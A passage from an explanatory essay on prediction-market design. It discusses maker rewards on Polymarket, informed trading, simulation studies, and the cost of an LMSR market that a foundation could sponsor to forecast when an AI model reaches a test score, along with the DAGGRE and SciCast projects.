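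Makers can avoid much of that risk by cancelling their offers when they suspect news. Under Polymarket's formula, a maker who withdraws their offers for ten minutes misses ten of the day's 1,440 checks and loses about 0.7% of the day's reward. The reward therefore does little to keep offers in place when informed people want to trade.

*Who Aggregates Information?* (Zang, Andrade and Nakajima, 2026) models how this problem determines where informed people trade. A maker who posts an offer before news arrives has to keep it outside the range of prices the news might produce, or informed traders will take it. In the model, informed people therefore trade with an LMSR if one exists, and the order book mostly serves people who overpay. The paper also reports that in 275 five-minute Bitcoin markets on Polymarket, regular makers earned 91.4% of their profit at settlement and the rest from trading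 before it. The data include no automated maker, so they can't show whether informed traders would choose to trade with one.

If rewards are large enough to bring makers' offers inside that range, informed traders can profit from those offers, and part of the sponsor's money reaches these traders through the makers. Smaller rewards mainly pay for narrow spreads in quiet periods. Makers also earn rewards for staying close to the current midpoint. When v is 3 cents, someone who thinks the midpoint is 5 cents too high earns no rewards for quoting around their own estimate. They would first have to move the midpoint by trading against the existing offers at their own expense.

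Dalen (2026), in *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets*, proposes a way to test this with real markets. Designated makers, rewards and automated trading begin at different times in different markets, so a researcher could compare markets that have just gained one of them with similar markets that haven't yet. The test should measure forecast accuracy and the prices slow traders actually pay, as well as the spread.

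Dalen has so far run the analysis only on 320 simulated markets. Rewards narrowed the spread by about 0.4 cents and increased the number of contracts on offer by 13%, but had no clear effect on accuracy. When news arrived, small, slow traders paid slightly more in markets with more professional trading, while informed traders paid less. Dalen built such differences into the simulation, so finding them there is not evidence about Kalshi or Polymarket, though they are what a study of real markets should look for.

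A different simulation, in *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), suggests that the benefits of liquidity and information depend on each other. Better liquidity raised a combined score for market quality by 0.37 when it was the first improvement and by nothing when it was the last. Better information raised the score by 0.09 when it came first and by 0.33 when it came last, after trading had become cheaper.

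### A budget for an AI forecast

A foundation that wants to know when an AI model will first reach a given score on a given test could run one LMSR market with five outcomes: 2027, 2028, 2029, 2030 and later. One formula sets all five prices, so they always add up to $1, and "by 2029" can never cost more than "by 2030". Buying YES on every outcome costs more when each outcome has its own order book. In 16,036 Polymarket events, Zang and colleagues found that this cost rose with the number of outcomes, by about 10 cents between two outcomes and ten.

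The foundation then has to set b high enough to make research worth doing. An analyst who discovers that an outcome priced at 10% has a 20% chance expects to make $44 when b is $1,000. For the analyst to expect $500, roughly the price of a day's work, b has to be about $11,300. If the outcomes start at equal prices, the foundation's maximum loss is then b × ln 5, or about $18,200. That would pay for at most 36 such days over four years, and fewer if some of it goes to people who trade first when the result becomes obvious.

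The analyst has to stake about $1,330 to make that trade. If the result takes three years and the analyst could earn 8% a year elsewhere, forgoing that return costs $346 of the $500, so the foundation also has to pay interest on positions or choose a much larger b. It also matters that the foundation chooses a test an outsider can check, because with a market on whether a company announces AGI, it would spend the same money on forecasts of what executives will say.

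Kalshi and Polymarket don't run automated market makers, but the foundation could imitate one by posting offers at the formula's prices. With b at $11,300, it would offer about 690 YES contracts between 20 and 21 cents and update all five order books after every trade. A reward of $100 a day until the end of 2030 would cost $146,000, eight times the LMSR's maximum loss, and most of it would pay for offers on days without new information.

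The foundation might also want conditional forecasts, such as the chance of reaching the score by 2029 if an AI bill becomes law. Hanson showed that a single LMSR covering every combination of such events has no higher maximum expected cost than separate markets on each, if b stays the same. In the combined market, a bet on the score given the bill doesn't change the probability of the bill. Computing power limits how many events the market can cover, because each added yes-or-no question doubles the number of combinations.

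US intelligence agencies have paid for markets of this kind. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2016) describes DAGGRE, which ran from 2011 to 2013 with about 100 questions on foreign events at a time and about 300 users a month. It paid users $3,000 a month, but not for accuracy. Its successor, SciCast, covered science and technology and planned to have about 1,000 questions at a time and 3,000 unpaid users a month.
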